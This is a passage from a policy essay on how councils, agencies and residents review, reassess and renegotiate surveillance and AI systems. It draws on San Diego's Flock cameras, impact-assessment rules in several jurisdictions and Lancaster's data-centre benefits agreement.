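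News broke on Thursday 12 November that San Diego police, in an internal investigation, had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly in an inappropriate relationship. The news proved decisive, and Campillo and another supporter, Marni von Wilpert, withdrew their backing. The next day Gloria, who in October had said that limiting the readers meant "making life easier for criminals", promised not to veto a vote to end their use.

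Police replied that the search was within the rules, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), a repost of a report by the television station NBC 7. They said their use policy did not limit the license plate readers to criminal investigations, and that internal affairs had used them in six inquiries, each about a specific allegation of misconduct. If the police were right, the council had renewed the terms that allowed the search just eleven months earlier, and neither the council nor the board had ruled out such searches. The ordinance's definition of surveillance technology also excludes technology used to investigate city employees' conduct, although this search tracked a member of the public too.

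The council normally takes the yearly police report in December. LaCava moved it to Monday 16 November, four days after the news. After several hours of almost entirely hostile comment, all seven members present voted to withdraw the police department's authorisation to use the readers. The council also voted 5–2 to withdraw authorisation for the streetlight cameras, and kept dozens of other police technologies.

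By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators handling the closure. The city kept footage that officers had already saved as evidence and asked Flock to erase the rest. Flock confirmed on 20 November that it had disconnected its services. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) noted that the cameras were still on their poles. Police said that Ubicquia would take them down at no cost to the city.

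### Did the yearly vote cause the reversal?

The readers ended at a yearly review, so it is tempting to credit the review. The order of events suggests otherwise.

Without a yearly review, San Diego's council would probably have voted to end the contract at about the same time. A council can cut funding or end a contract at any time, and San Diego's came within one vote of doing so in June, during the budget process. The budget committee's October vote was also outside the yearly review, and by then five of the nine council members opposed the readers. The members who changed their minds cited immigration enforcement and the tracking of the officer, which the press had made public. At the previous yearly review, the board had advised the same council to stop using the readers, and the council had voted to continue. LaCava also changed the date of the review in response to the news.

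The coalition had also been fighting street cameras since before the ordinance existed, and opposition to Flock was growing across the country. San Diego's first camera network closed in 2020 without a scheduled vote.

But the review did affect what the council ended. The November vote withdrew the police's permission to use plate readers, so a new supplier would need a new approval, with an impact report, public meetings and the three findings. Cancelling only Flock's contract would have left that permission in place. LaCava and Lee had already asked for alternatives, and the ordinance lets the city sign new contracts under an approved use policy without further public review, unless the contracts expand what the technology can do.

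The review also let the council choose among individual technologies, which a vote on one contract would not. It has better evidence in its favour as a means of renegotiation. In 2025 the approaching vote gave police a reason to negotiate with the board, and they changed their audits, reports and sharing rules before the council met, although the board had no power to require this. Those changes did not prevent the disputed search in the internal investigation, but they were real changes to the terms.

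The yearly vote could have done more if permission had expired unless the council renewed it. From 13 October to 12 November, five council members opposed the readers and four supported them. Gloria also supported them, and overriding his veto takes six votes. Bowen (2026), in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*, pointed out that he could veto the committee's proposal if the full council adopted it. A mayor and four members could therefore have kept the cameras against a majority, as in the earlier example of a nine-member council. They could not have done so if the permission had needed renewal. Campillo's change of mind made the question moot, but the news that changed it could easily have broken after the vote.

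### Limits of the yearly review

In its November 2025 advice, the board noted that San Diego has no paid professional privacy staff, so employees who may lack the training handle compliance with the ordinance. The board's volunteers, who check that work, are in a similar position. In 2025 they had help from an analyst who had recently retired from the city of Portland, Oregon, and one member resigned in March 2026, during that year's review.

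If the board does not give its advice within 90 days, police can go to the council without it. On 1 February 2026, police notified the board that they wanted approval to keep using 54 technologies, according to Kellington's *Notification and Privacy Advisory Board Scheduling Request* (2026). If the clock started that day, the board's vote on 30 April came two days before the limit. Under the City of Berkeley's code, the police review commission has only 30 days to consider a new use policy.

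Without a fixed time limit, a board could block a technology by never meeting. San Diego could keep the limit but, if the board missed it, suspend an existing permission until the board had reported. This would give police a strong reason to supply complete information early. It would also let a board with too few members halt useful equipment, so it would be reasonable only if the city paid for staff.

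**Departments had years to submit older equipment for review.** The ordinance gave departments one year to put existing technologies through the process. In July 2023 the mayor's office told the council that more than 300 technologies would need review, according to StateScoop. If each technology needed one public meeting in each of nine districts, 300 citywide technologies would require 2,700 meetings. The council extended the deadline by three years, to September 2026. Until then, departments could keep using the equipment and sign new contracts for it without asking the board or the council.

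In early 2024 the council also shortened the list. The exemptions included fixed cameras that protect city buildings, case-management systems, several databases and city staff working on federal task forces. Courthouse News reported that US Customs and Border Protection also has access to one of the exempt police databases. EFF called the amendments a "stunning reversal". The city did have a practical problem, since reviewing badge readers and car-park sensors takes up volunteers' time on things that worry nobody. But the exemption for case-management systems matters for AI, because suppliers often add AI features to such software. An official interviewed by Zick, Kortz and colleagues described a welfare agency that acquired a case-ranking tool this way.

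In April 2026 the city still expected to bring the board more than 24 further technologies, with review and approval due by September.

The process covers a technology only if the department concludes that it meets the definition of surveillance technology. At the April 2026 meeting, the board and residents raised press reports of a possible contract for Nova, another Flock product. The city attorney replied that the agreement was only a trial and was not a surveillance technology for the board to consider. A city can refuse a technology most easily during a trial, so a review that begins afterward comes late. The board asked the city to tell it about potential contracts involving AI.

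San Diego's ordinance lets police skip approval in an emergency, which it defines as a danger of death or serious injury, or an imminent danger of significant property damage. City staff judge in good faith whether an emergency exists. They must report the use to the council and the board at once, use the technology only for that emergency, stop when it ends and destroy data that is not relevant. They must return borrowed equipment within 30 days unless they start the normal process or the council gives them longer. This is tighter than Detroit's exception, which let police define the emergency themselves. Still, only staff assess their own decision until the council sees their report, and the ordinance does not require an independent check.

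**A single meeting can cover many technologies.** In December 2025 the council considered 54 police technologies in almost six hours, including public comment, an average of less than seven minutes each. It passed 52 unanimously, and the debate was about the other two, the streetlights and the plate readers. In April 2026 the board also considered the plate readers separately, with one report on them and another on the other 53 technologies, all of which it accepted.

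Grouping items into one vote lets a council spend its time where people see a danger, and few residents want to spend an hour on each model of tactical robot. But the review then relies on outsiders to identify the danger. The plate readers faced organised opposition, backed by technical experts and a national scandal. Software that ranked people for police attention but drew little public notice would probably have passed among the 52. A simple remedy would be to let the board, or a set number of residents, pull any item out of the group for a separate vote.

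Residents can also enforce the ordinance in court. A person whose data the city handled in material violation of it can claim at least $1,000, or $100 a day if that is more. But the claimant must first give written notice, and the city then has 30 days to fix the problem. A court can award no more than $15,000 in legal fees, and few lawyers would take a case against a police department for that amount. Larger organisations may still sue, and in September 2026 the local foundation of the American Civil Liberties Union sued San Diego and its police over the Flock cameras.

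### Ballot measures

The council casts all of these votes, but in many American cities, residents who collect enough signatures can put a law to a public vote themselves. This is the closest they have to a right to demand a decision. Voters used this power to ban city use of facial recognition in Portland, Maine, in 2020 and in Bellingham, Washington, in 2021. Both bans were closer to refusing a system in advance than to withdrawing one that a police department depended on.

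Voters can also loosen oversight. San Francisco requires a yearly report on every technology that its Board of Supervisors, the city's council, has approved, according to the San Francisco Department of Public Health's *Annual Surveillance Reports*. In March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a use policy, and keep using it after that unless the supervisors vote to disapprove.

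Before Proposition E, San Francisco police needed six of the city's eleven supervisors to approve a new technology. Now the technology stays in use unless six supervisors vote against it, or eight if the mayor vetoes their decision. A police department with the mayor's support can therefore keep a technology with only four supervisors on its side.

Mayor London Breed, rather than residents, put Proposition E on the ballot, at a time when many voters were worried about crime. When officials as well as petitioners can call a vote, the power will sometimes serve the officials, who can choose the date and the wording. The result should still count, because voters chose freely. It suggests that a majority of voters may want less oversight than the campaigners who speak at council meetings, nearly all of whom in San Diego opposed the license plate readers.

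A public vote is also a poor way to protect the people a system acts on when they are few, like the claimants in the earlier fraud score example. It is also slower than a council decision. San Diego's council acted four days after the news about the police search, while a petition would have taken months to reach an election.

A ballot measure is a good way to bind the council. In California, a council generally cannot repeal or amend an ordinance that voters adopted by petition unless the measure itself allows it. San Diego's ordinance makes continued use the default, and a measure could reverse that by ending a permission unless the council renews it by a set date each year. Five councilmembers could still renew the cameras, but they could not remove the requirement to vote.

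## Repeating the impact assessment after deployment

San Diego's police must report every year on each surveillance technology they use. But surveillance ordinances rarely cover welfare scoring systems or chatbots. The main check on those is an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured study of how a system is likely to affect people. An agency does this study before it starts using the system, and a reassessment repeats it during use.

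Agencies also make narrower checks. An audit tests a system against a standard, such as a maximum error rate or a rule about who may search the data. A privacy assessment deals with the personal data a system collects and the risks of holding it. Technical monitoring records accuracy, faults and delays while the system runs. An impact assessment may draw on all of these, but it also covers who the system's mistakes will harm and how badly, whether the agency can undo the harm, and which safeguards would make the system acceptable.

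### What a second assessment adds

The imaginary town's fraud score flags 500 of its 5,000 claimants, 380 of them honest. Suppose the council approved the score on the condition that a flag only tells officials which files to read first, while payments continue. An honest claimant who is flagged then loses almost nothing. A year later the benefits office is short of staff and connects the score to the payment system, so that a flag stops payments until an official reads the file. If the wait is six weeks and the benefit is £100 a week, the 380 honest claimants together go without £228,000, almost as much as the £240,000 the score recovers for the town.

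If an AI system's use changed but its software did not, monitoring would show the same error rate, an accuracy audit would reach the same result and a privacy assessment would list the same data. Any harm from the change would become visible only when somebody compared the system's current use with the use that was approved, which is the purpose of a reassessment.

Repeating the assessment also replaces guesses with facts. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that Canadian federal departments must complete, instructs officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. Missing information therefore makes a new system look safer. After a year of use, the office knows how many honest people it has flagged, so it can no longer default to the lowest score on that question.

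A system's effects can change even when the software and the way staff use it stay the same. Zick and colleagues give the example of a new guideline that lowers the age for cancer screening, so that a tumour detector receives scans of younger patients than those it was trained on. A benefits office has the same problem when a factory closes and many people apply for the first time. A duty to reassess only after software changes would not cover either case. Reassessment on a fixed date would detect both changes, though perhaps late.

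### Five rules compared

Three of the main legal duties bind agencies now, one starts in December 2027, and New York repealed the fifth before it took effect.

| Rule | What triggers a new assessment | Who makes it | Are affected people heard? | Is it published? | Does a bad result oblige anyone to stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (in force) | The department's own schedule; a change in function or scope | The department that uses the system | No duty; the form asks whom the department consulted | Yes | No; a higher score brings stricter safeguards |
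| EU data protection law, GDPR article 35 (in force) | A change in the risk | The body responsible for the data | Where appropriate | No duty | The body must consult the regulator if the risk stays high, and the regulator can ban the processing |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 (in force) | A schedule; a significant modification | The agency, with a reviewer from inside it | Feedback where appropriate | No duty; agencies publish an inventory and summaries of waivers | Yes, if required safeguards are missing or the agency cannot reduce the risk |
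| EU AI Act, articles 26 and 27 (from 2 December 2027) | The agency considers its first assessment out of date | The agency that uses the system | Encouraged | A summary, with exceptions for policing and migration | The agency must suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses an unacceptable risk |
| New York's 2025 act (repealed) | Two years; a planned material change | The agency | No duty | Yes, with redactions | Yes, if outcomes are discriminatory or biased |

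None of these rules gives the people affected a right to demand a reassessment. A claimant can complain, including to a regulator under the GDPR, but the assessment is repeated either when the agency chooses or on a set schedule.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Canadian questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. The risk score as a percentage of the maximum sets the impact level: up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and above 75% is Level IV (very high impact). If a department's mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from its risk score.

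Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system's impact level determines its safeguards. Systems at Levels I and II can make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the system also needs approval to operate, from the head of the department at Level III and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at Level IV.

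Departments complete the questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before it goes live, and they publish the second version. After that, they must review the questionnaire whenever the system's function or scope changes and on a schedule they choose, although the guidance suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or score at Level III or IV. The current guidance also requires each update to be approved, as proposed in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

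If a Canadian federal department ran the town's benefits tool, connecting flags to payments would change the tool's scope. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after a significant modification. Suppose the tool first scored 80 points, or 47%, which put it at Level II. The new answers about lost income and how long the harm lasts add 14 points, raising the score to 94, or 56%, which is Level III. A human must then make the final decision to suspend a payment, and the head of the department must approve the system.

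The department can avoid this by scoring at least 60 of the 75 mitigation points, which earns the 15% deduction. Its 94 points then become 79.9, or 47%, and the tool stays at Level II. The questions about consultation carry only 10 of the mitigation points, so a department that has consulted nobody can still score 65 and qualify. The system could then keep stopping people's income without a human decision and without the department having asked any claimants about it.

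This is a flaw in the scoring method more than in the idea of a score. Capping the deduction for systems that can cut off income, or requiring departments to consult the people affected before they qualify for it, would fix most of the problem.

The directive covers only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so it leaves out many of the systems that services have depended on longest. It also makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for the assessment, so the official whose budget and staff rely on the system reports on whether it does harm.

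### Europe's two duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people. Under Article 35(11), the body responsible must, where necessary, review whether it is handling the data as the assessment described, at least when the risk changes. This rule suits the benefits tool, because the risk to claimants has risen sharply although the data and software are the same. If the review shows a high risk that the agency cannot reduce, the agency must consult the data protection regulator before going ahead. The GDPR also restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing, so automatic suspension could be unlawful whatever the review found.

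The duty's weakness is that the agency carries it out mostly in private. The agency decides whether a review is necessary, seeks claimants' views only where it thinks this appropriate, and does not have to publish anything, so a claimant whose payment stops may never learn that the agency promised the opposite in an assessment.

The written requirements of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, go further. The Act classifies software that public authorities use to decide on benefits as high-risk. Article 27 requires a public body to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses such a system. The assessment must cover how the body will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harms they face, how humans will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. The body must send the results to the national market surveillance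 authority. If it later considers that any of these details has changed, it must update them, but the Act sets no interval for updates.

Article 26 imposes a stronger duty on agencies to monitor high-risk systems in use. If an agency has reason to believe that using a system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable, it must tell the supplier and the authority and suspend use. It must also follow the supplier's instructions. If these describe a tool for sorting files, the benefits office breaks them by using the system to stop payments.

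Agencies were due to start following both articles on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for systems of this kind as 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the amendments mainly change deadlines and that the Act still applies stricter rules to riskier systems. The 2024 text had given public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already on the market into line. For a system already in use, the EU's most specific duty to reassess may therefore be years away, and until it applies the GDPR governs reassessment.

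### New York's duty, enacted twice and removed twice

New York State's legislature has twice passed a law requiring agencies to repeat their impact assessments or publicly account for them, and both times it removed the requirement within about two months of the governor signing the law.

The first was the LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024. It required state agencies to keep meaningful human review of automated decisions and to prepare impact assessments for the governor and legislature. Amendments signed on 14 February 2025 replaced both requirements with published lists of the software that agencies use in employment decisions, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. The amended law also created an inventory of the state's AI systems.

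The second act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, was stronger and covered counties, cities and school districts as well as the state. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2025), an agency had to repeat its assessment at least every two years, and before any material change that might alter the tool's outcome or effect, and had to publish the result. If an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the tool and any information it had produced. None of the other four rules has such a direct consequence for a finding.

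This act would have worked less well at the benefits office than it first appears. The office changed what happens after a flag but not the tool itself, so it could have argued that it had made no material change. It would still have had to do an assessment at the two-year date, but that could have been up to a year after the suspensions began. The act also let agencies redact assessments of tools that detect fraud, which might have hidden the facts claimants needed. The duty to stop applied to bias, so the office could have kept freezing honest people's money if the 380 wrong flags fell evenly across every group in the town.

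The act's assessment rules never took effect. They were due to start a year after the act was signed, but the first section of a follow-up bill repealed the whole article that contained them (New York State Senate, 2026). BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026) records that the governor signed this bill on 13 February 2026. Two online copies of the state's code still print the rules, which could mislead residents, but the signed repeal is the better guide. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503* gives the rules an expiry date of July 2028, and Counsel Stack's *Impact assessments* gives them a start date of 19 December 2026.

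In its place, local governments, school districts and public universities must publish a list of the automated tools they use in employment decisions, "to the extent feasible". That list does not help someone whose benefit has stopped. The 2026 act kept protections for public employees' jobs, which suggests that public employees had better-organised representatives than benefit recipients when the legislature settled the final terms.

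### The American federal rule

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. An agency must assess such a system before deploying it, compare it with the process it replaces, and state when it will reassess. It must also reassess after a significant modification, which includes a significant change in the system's context, scope or intended purpose. That definition would cover the benefits office because it applies to how staff use a tool as well as to the tool itself.

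A reviewer who took no part in developing the system must comment on the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the remaining risk, but both can be employees of the agency that wants to keep the system.

Of the rules in force, the memorandum comes closest to reversing the default. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make high-impact systems comply, and they must safely discontinue any that do not. But each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This is easiest to argue for the systems that services depend on most, which are already the hardest to remove. Waivers must be recertified every year, and the agency must publish a summary of each.

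The memorandum presumes that software for detecting benefit fraud is high-impact, but an agency can also avoid the assessment from the start by documenting that the output of a particular use is not a principal basis for any decision. A federal version of the benefits office could truthfully have claimed this while officials read every file. Once a flag alone is enough to stop payments, the exemption no longer applies, and the agency should make its first full assessment. Whether it does depends on someone at the agency remembering why the tool was exempt.

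### What agencies have done

The evidence on compliance is best for the American government, which publishes an inventory of its AI uses. For 2025, 41 agencies reported 3,611 systems, 445 of them high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted from the official file 37 high-impact systems with a finished impact assessment and 91 with one in progress. For the other 317, or 71%, agencies had not reported an assessment.

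As AI Analytics stresses, a blank entry does not necessarily mean that an agency skipped the assessment. Some of the 445 systems were also not yet in use, so no assessment was due for them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Even if half of the agencies responsible had done the work without recording it, a large share of these uses would remain in doubt. Neither count separates first assessments from repeated ones, so they don't show how many agencies have repeated an assessment.

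The April deadline was a real test of the duty to stop. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies, some of which did not reply. Their findings include:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to the stage before deployment or retired them.
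- The Department of Labor said that it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, and listed one remaining high-impact system.
- The Department of Energy relabelled two systems, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact.
- The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system, and its one deployed high-impact use had still not met every requirement.
- Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventory.

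A deadline after which use stopped by default did therefore get some systems out of use, which the other rules have not been shown to do. But an agency also missed the deadline and carried on. None of the agencies told FedScoop that a repeated assessment had found a system harmful. They seem to have withdrawn systems that they thought were not worth the paperwork. That may be a sensible way to drop marginal software, but it is weak evidence that reassessment removes harmful systems, because an agency would do the paperwork for a harmful system that had strong internal support.

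The evidence for Canada is thinner. Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024) lists employment, transport and veterans' agencies and the national police among those that have used the questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists periodic review among the directive's challenges. Zick and colleagues found that the directive recommends monitoring after purchase but prescribes no method or schedule for it. Officials in the governments they studied told them that some agencies did not know impact assessments existed.

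Kaye also notes that the Canadian government has repeatedly revised the questionnaire and its scoring. These revisions are good maintenance, but they make scores harder to compare over time. If a system scores 47% in 2022 and 56% in 2026, part of the rise may come from the new questions. An agency could account for this by answering the old version again alongside the new one.

### Agencies as judges of their own systems

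Critics of reassessment object that the agency is evaluating its own work. Its staff chose the system, its managers would have to explain a bad result, and the agency would pay the cost of abandoning the system. Under all five rules, the agency conducts the assessment, and the most an outsider does is receive it as a regulator or comment on it as an expert.

The American figures give this objection some support. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier category, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also applied a new label to 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but agencies judged not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased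 by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that it is often hard to tell whether a system is a principal basis, and that the wording gives a loophole to officials who want one.

But some of those judgements will be right, and the new category is narrower than the old one, so a system could leave it without anyone misapplying the rules. An office assistant that drafts emails probably does not belong in the same class as a fraud score. Of the matched uses that counted as risky in 2024, 85% kept the label, and agencies added it to eight uses that had not carried it before. This looks more like a bias in borderline cases than a wholesale escape from the category. Those cases still matter because they include software that ranks threats for FBI field offices.

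Defenders of assessment reply that a published record is useful even when its author is biased. The benefits office would have had to state at the start that flags never stop payments. A claimant whose money has stopped can then point to a signed document and ask who approved the change. She only has to show that the office is doing something it said it would not do, not that the algorithm is unfair, which she could hardly prove without the data.

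I find this reply convincing for changes of use and much less so for objections to the system itself.

The parents who told researchers that Allegheny County's tool treats poverty as danger could not show that the county broke a promise, because the tool does what the county said it would. If the agency writes the assessment, it can leave out their objection, as the county's other documents did.

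The record also has to exist and stay readable. Brookings could count the 32 reclassified systems only because agencies had published two years of inventories, which supports the defenders' argument. But Friedler told FedScoop that some agencies published less in 2025 than the year before, and that Veterans Affairs gave less detail on how it protected veterans. M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who found a contradiction in a federal agency's record could embarrass the agency but could not sue it under the memorandum.

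A published record would be more useful if outsiders had some standing to act on it. Under Mackenzie-Gray Scott's proposals for Britain, an agency that wants to repurpose a system would have to get it reassessed and reauthorised, and periodic audits could supply expert technical evidence to people who challenge a system in court. He also wants an independent oversight authority that answers to Parliament, because he thinks members of the public should not have to find harmful systems themselves. Existing rules mostly lack the reauthorisation step. They require an agency to study the change, but usually let the same agency approve it.

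The imaginary town's council could write three conditions into the original approval. First, a flag may not stop a payment until the office has published a new assessment next to the old one and the council has voted on the difference. Second, fifty claimants can require an assessment at any time. Third, if an assessment is more than three months late, the office goes back to reading files in the order they arrived. This is slower, but staff will still know how to do it if they have kept in practice.

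## Community benefits agreements and the right to reopen them

A repeated impact assessment can show claimants that a benefits office has changed how it uses their fraud scores, but it gives them no role in negotiating the change. A contract could give them one. In a community benefits agreement, a developer makes binding promises to the people a project will affect, usually in return for their support. Agreements connected with AI have so far mostly concerned data centres, not the use of AI in public services, but they still show what happens when people agree to written terms for a long project and later want to change them.

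### Who signs, and what each side gives

A developer typically signs a community benefits agreement with a coalition of local groups, such as unions, churches and residents' associations. The developer promises jobs, money or limits on nuisance, and the coalition promises to support the project or not to sue. In 2018 the coalition Stand Up Nashville backed the rezoning of land for a soccer stadium in return for living-wage jobs, affordable housing and a childcare centre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*.

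Judges generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something for it, so a community group may have to prove that it gave something up. Make Justice Normal's *Enforceability of Community Benefits Agreements*, which summarises a law-journal article by Hannah Stephan, describes this as one of three weak points in community benefits agreements. The other two are that a company that buys the site may escape the promises unless the contract binds later owners, and that residents who did not sign may have no right to sue, even though the developer made the promises for their benefit.

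Judges also have to be able to tell whether the developer broke its promise. They can check a promise to hire 30% of workers from certain postcodes against the payroll, but a developer might satisfy a promise of "good faith efforts" by holding a job fair. In St. Louis, a data centre developer must make "reasonable efforts" to get half its energy from renewable sources within five years, and if it fails, it must only "endeavor" to buy credits (Columbia Law School, *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*, 2026). A promise to agree on something later is weaker still, because courts are reluctant to write the missing terms.

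A community benefits agreement needs a way to check compliance, through yearly reports, independent audits or a community board with access to records. A signatory who finds a breach normally sends a written notice, gives the developer time to fix it, and goes to mediation, arbitration or court if the developer doesn't. Many data centre agreements run for ten to twenty years.

People use the name for several arrangements that give residents very different powers.

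| Arrangement | Who makes the promise, and to whom | Who can enforce it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community benefits agreement | A developer, to community groups | The groups that signed | Nashville's stadium |
| Development agreement | A developer, to a city or county | The city or county | Cedar Rapids, Iowa: an $18 million community fund, and a 70% tax rebate for the developer |
| Voluntary pledge | A developer, to the public | Usually nobody | Pennsylvania's data centre standards of May 2026 |
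| Law | The council or legislature binds every developer | Public authorities and sometimes residents | Lancaster's data centre zoning rules of July 2026 |

Pennsylvania turned voluntary standards for large data centres into a condition for reviewing permit applications. In May 2026 the state published the standards, which developers could accept in exchange for benefits such as faster permits, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). In August, Governor Josh Shapiro ordered the state's environment department to review permit applications only from developers who had made a legally binding commitment to the standards and had local approval, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order on Data Center Development* (2026).

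The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) compares ten data centre agreements, several of which its researchers obtained through public records requests. Only the one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is called a community benefits agreement, and it is between developers and the city, with no community group as a signatory. The comparison covers topics from taxes to electronic waste, but not what the computers are used for.

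There are few exceptions. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that negotiators could address AI operations and data sourcing, but notes that such terms are "not as common yet". A Māori community in New Zealand wrote a licence requiring that benefits from the use of its data return to the community. Some union contracts limit how employers use AI. None of these is a contract between a public agency and the people its system scores.

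### Lancaster's twenty-year agreement

In February 2025 Lancaster's zoning officer advised that existing rules allowed data centres on two former industrial sites. In The Keystone's *Lancaster residents oppose plans for new AI data centers* (2025), Frank Arcoleo of the campaign group Lancaster Stands Up says that officials had quietly classified the buildings as warehouses. Reber's *Data center noise won't be regulated by Lancaster city ordinances* reported that the city's noise ordinance would not restrict the data centres either, because it did not cover industrial noise. The developers had bought the sites and started demolition by the time the city presented the community benefits agreement.

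The agreement is between the city and the three companies that own the land. The table describes the November 2025 draft of the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), whose main terms match the city's later summary.

| Subject | Promise | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | No louder at nearby homes and parks than before construction | The city can request a retest after complaints only once every two years |
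| Electricity | All from clean sources, including through the purchase of certificates | Proof of a ten-year supply contract settles the promise for the full twenty years |
| Water | At most 20,000 gallons of municipal water a day at each site | The yearly report to the council covers only electricity |
| Money | $20 million, in eight payments of $2.5 million | Every payment depends on one of the two eastern buildings, and an owner that never starts its building owes nothing for it |
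| Jobs | A plan with percentage goals for local hiring | Good-faith efforts, with no required minimum |

Some of these promises are valuable. The water cap is a real limit, since the sites' previous user consumed 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. Either a $20 million letter of credit or a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million secures the contributions. The letter of credit lets the city collect from a bank if a company does not pay.

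The electricity promise is weaker than it looks. If a building opens in 2027 with a ten-year supply contract, the contract ends in 2037 but the agreement runs until 2045. For those last eight years, the owner could buy power from any source. The yearly report would show the change, but the city would have no remedy. An owner can also satisfy the promise with a contract for only 60% clean power if it pays $5 million for an eastern building or $10 million for the western one.

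Enforcing the noise limit would be slow. A resident complains, and the city decides whether the complaint is reasonable. If it is, the owner tests its own site. If the site fails, the owner has 30 days to fix the fault, or 60 if the repair takes longer, and after that the city can ask a court for an order. The city describes stopping operations as its strongest remedy. If the site passes, even on a cool day when the fans are quiet, the city cannot request another test for two years. The resident cannot enforce the agreement in court because it excludes enforcement by anyone who did not sign.

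The city has no right to reopen the terms. Its lawyers could cite the duty in section 9.1 to negotiate in good faith "all matters relating hereto", but that section concerns disputes and does not require the parties to agree. Any amendment needs the signatures of the city and all the owners, so one company could block a change that everyone else wanted. The agreement provides for one future negotiation, about ending it early if the data centres close.

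In return, the city promised that the zoning rules it was preparing for data centres would not affect these projects, although the western site loses the exemption if its owner does not submit plans within two years. This now looks like a large concession, because the two sites are exempt from the rules the council passed in July 2026. Those rules limit new data centres to 16 parcels of land and require special approval, noise and air-quality testing, and decommissioning plans, according to a meeting summary by Govly (2026).

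Other developers have won similar protection. In DeKalb, Illinois, later local ordinances do not apply to the developers unless the developers accept them. In Frederick County, Maryland, the county breaches its agreement if it reduces the building density allowed on the site. These clauses are the opposite of a reopener, since they stop the public side from changing the terms even by passing a law.

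### Why bargaining power falls after approval

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what happens in every future circumstance, and almost all long contracts are incomplete. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that the important question is then who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out. That right usually belongs to the owner of the asset. The other side has to bargain for anything different, and what it can get depends on what would happen if the talks failed.

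Suppose a data centre is worth $100 million to its developer in one town and $80 million at the next-best site, and would do $6 million of harm to its neighbours. Before approval, the council can refuse, and the developer would then go elsewhere. After subtracting the harm, building in the town creates $94 million, which is $14 million more than building at the next-best site. If the two sides split this gain equally, the neighbours receive $6 million for the harm and $7 million as their share, or $13 million in total.

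After approval, the building will go ahead whether or not the neighbours agree. The worst they can do is bring a lawsuit that costs the developer $2 million in delay and themselves $1 million in fees. Settling saves $3 million in total, and an equal split gives the neighbours $1.5 million. Not suing already saves them $1 million of that, so the developer pays them the remaining $0.5 million. This is 96% less than before, although the harm is the same.

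This supports the Federation of American Scientists' advice to negotiate early. The Federation attributes several gaps in Lancaster's agreement, including the lack of hiring targets and of an independent community board, to talks that began after the zoning opinions and the first demolition. In the same memo, it praises Lancaster as an example of what cities can win "before key approvals are locked in". The dates fit the criticism better than the praise, although one case cannot show what earlier talks would have produced.

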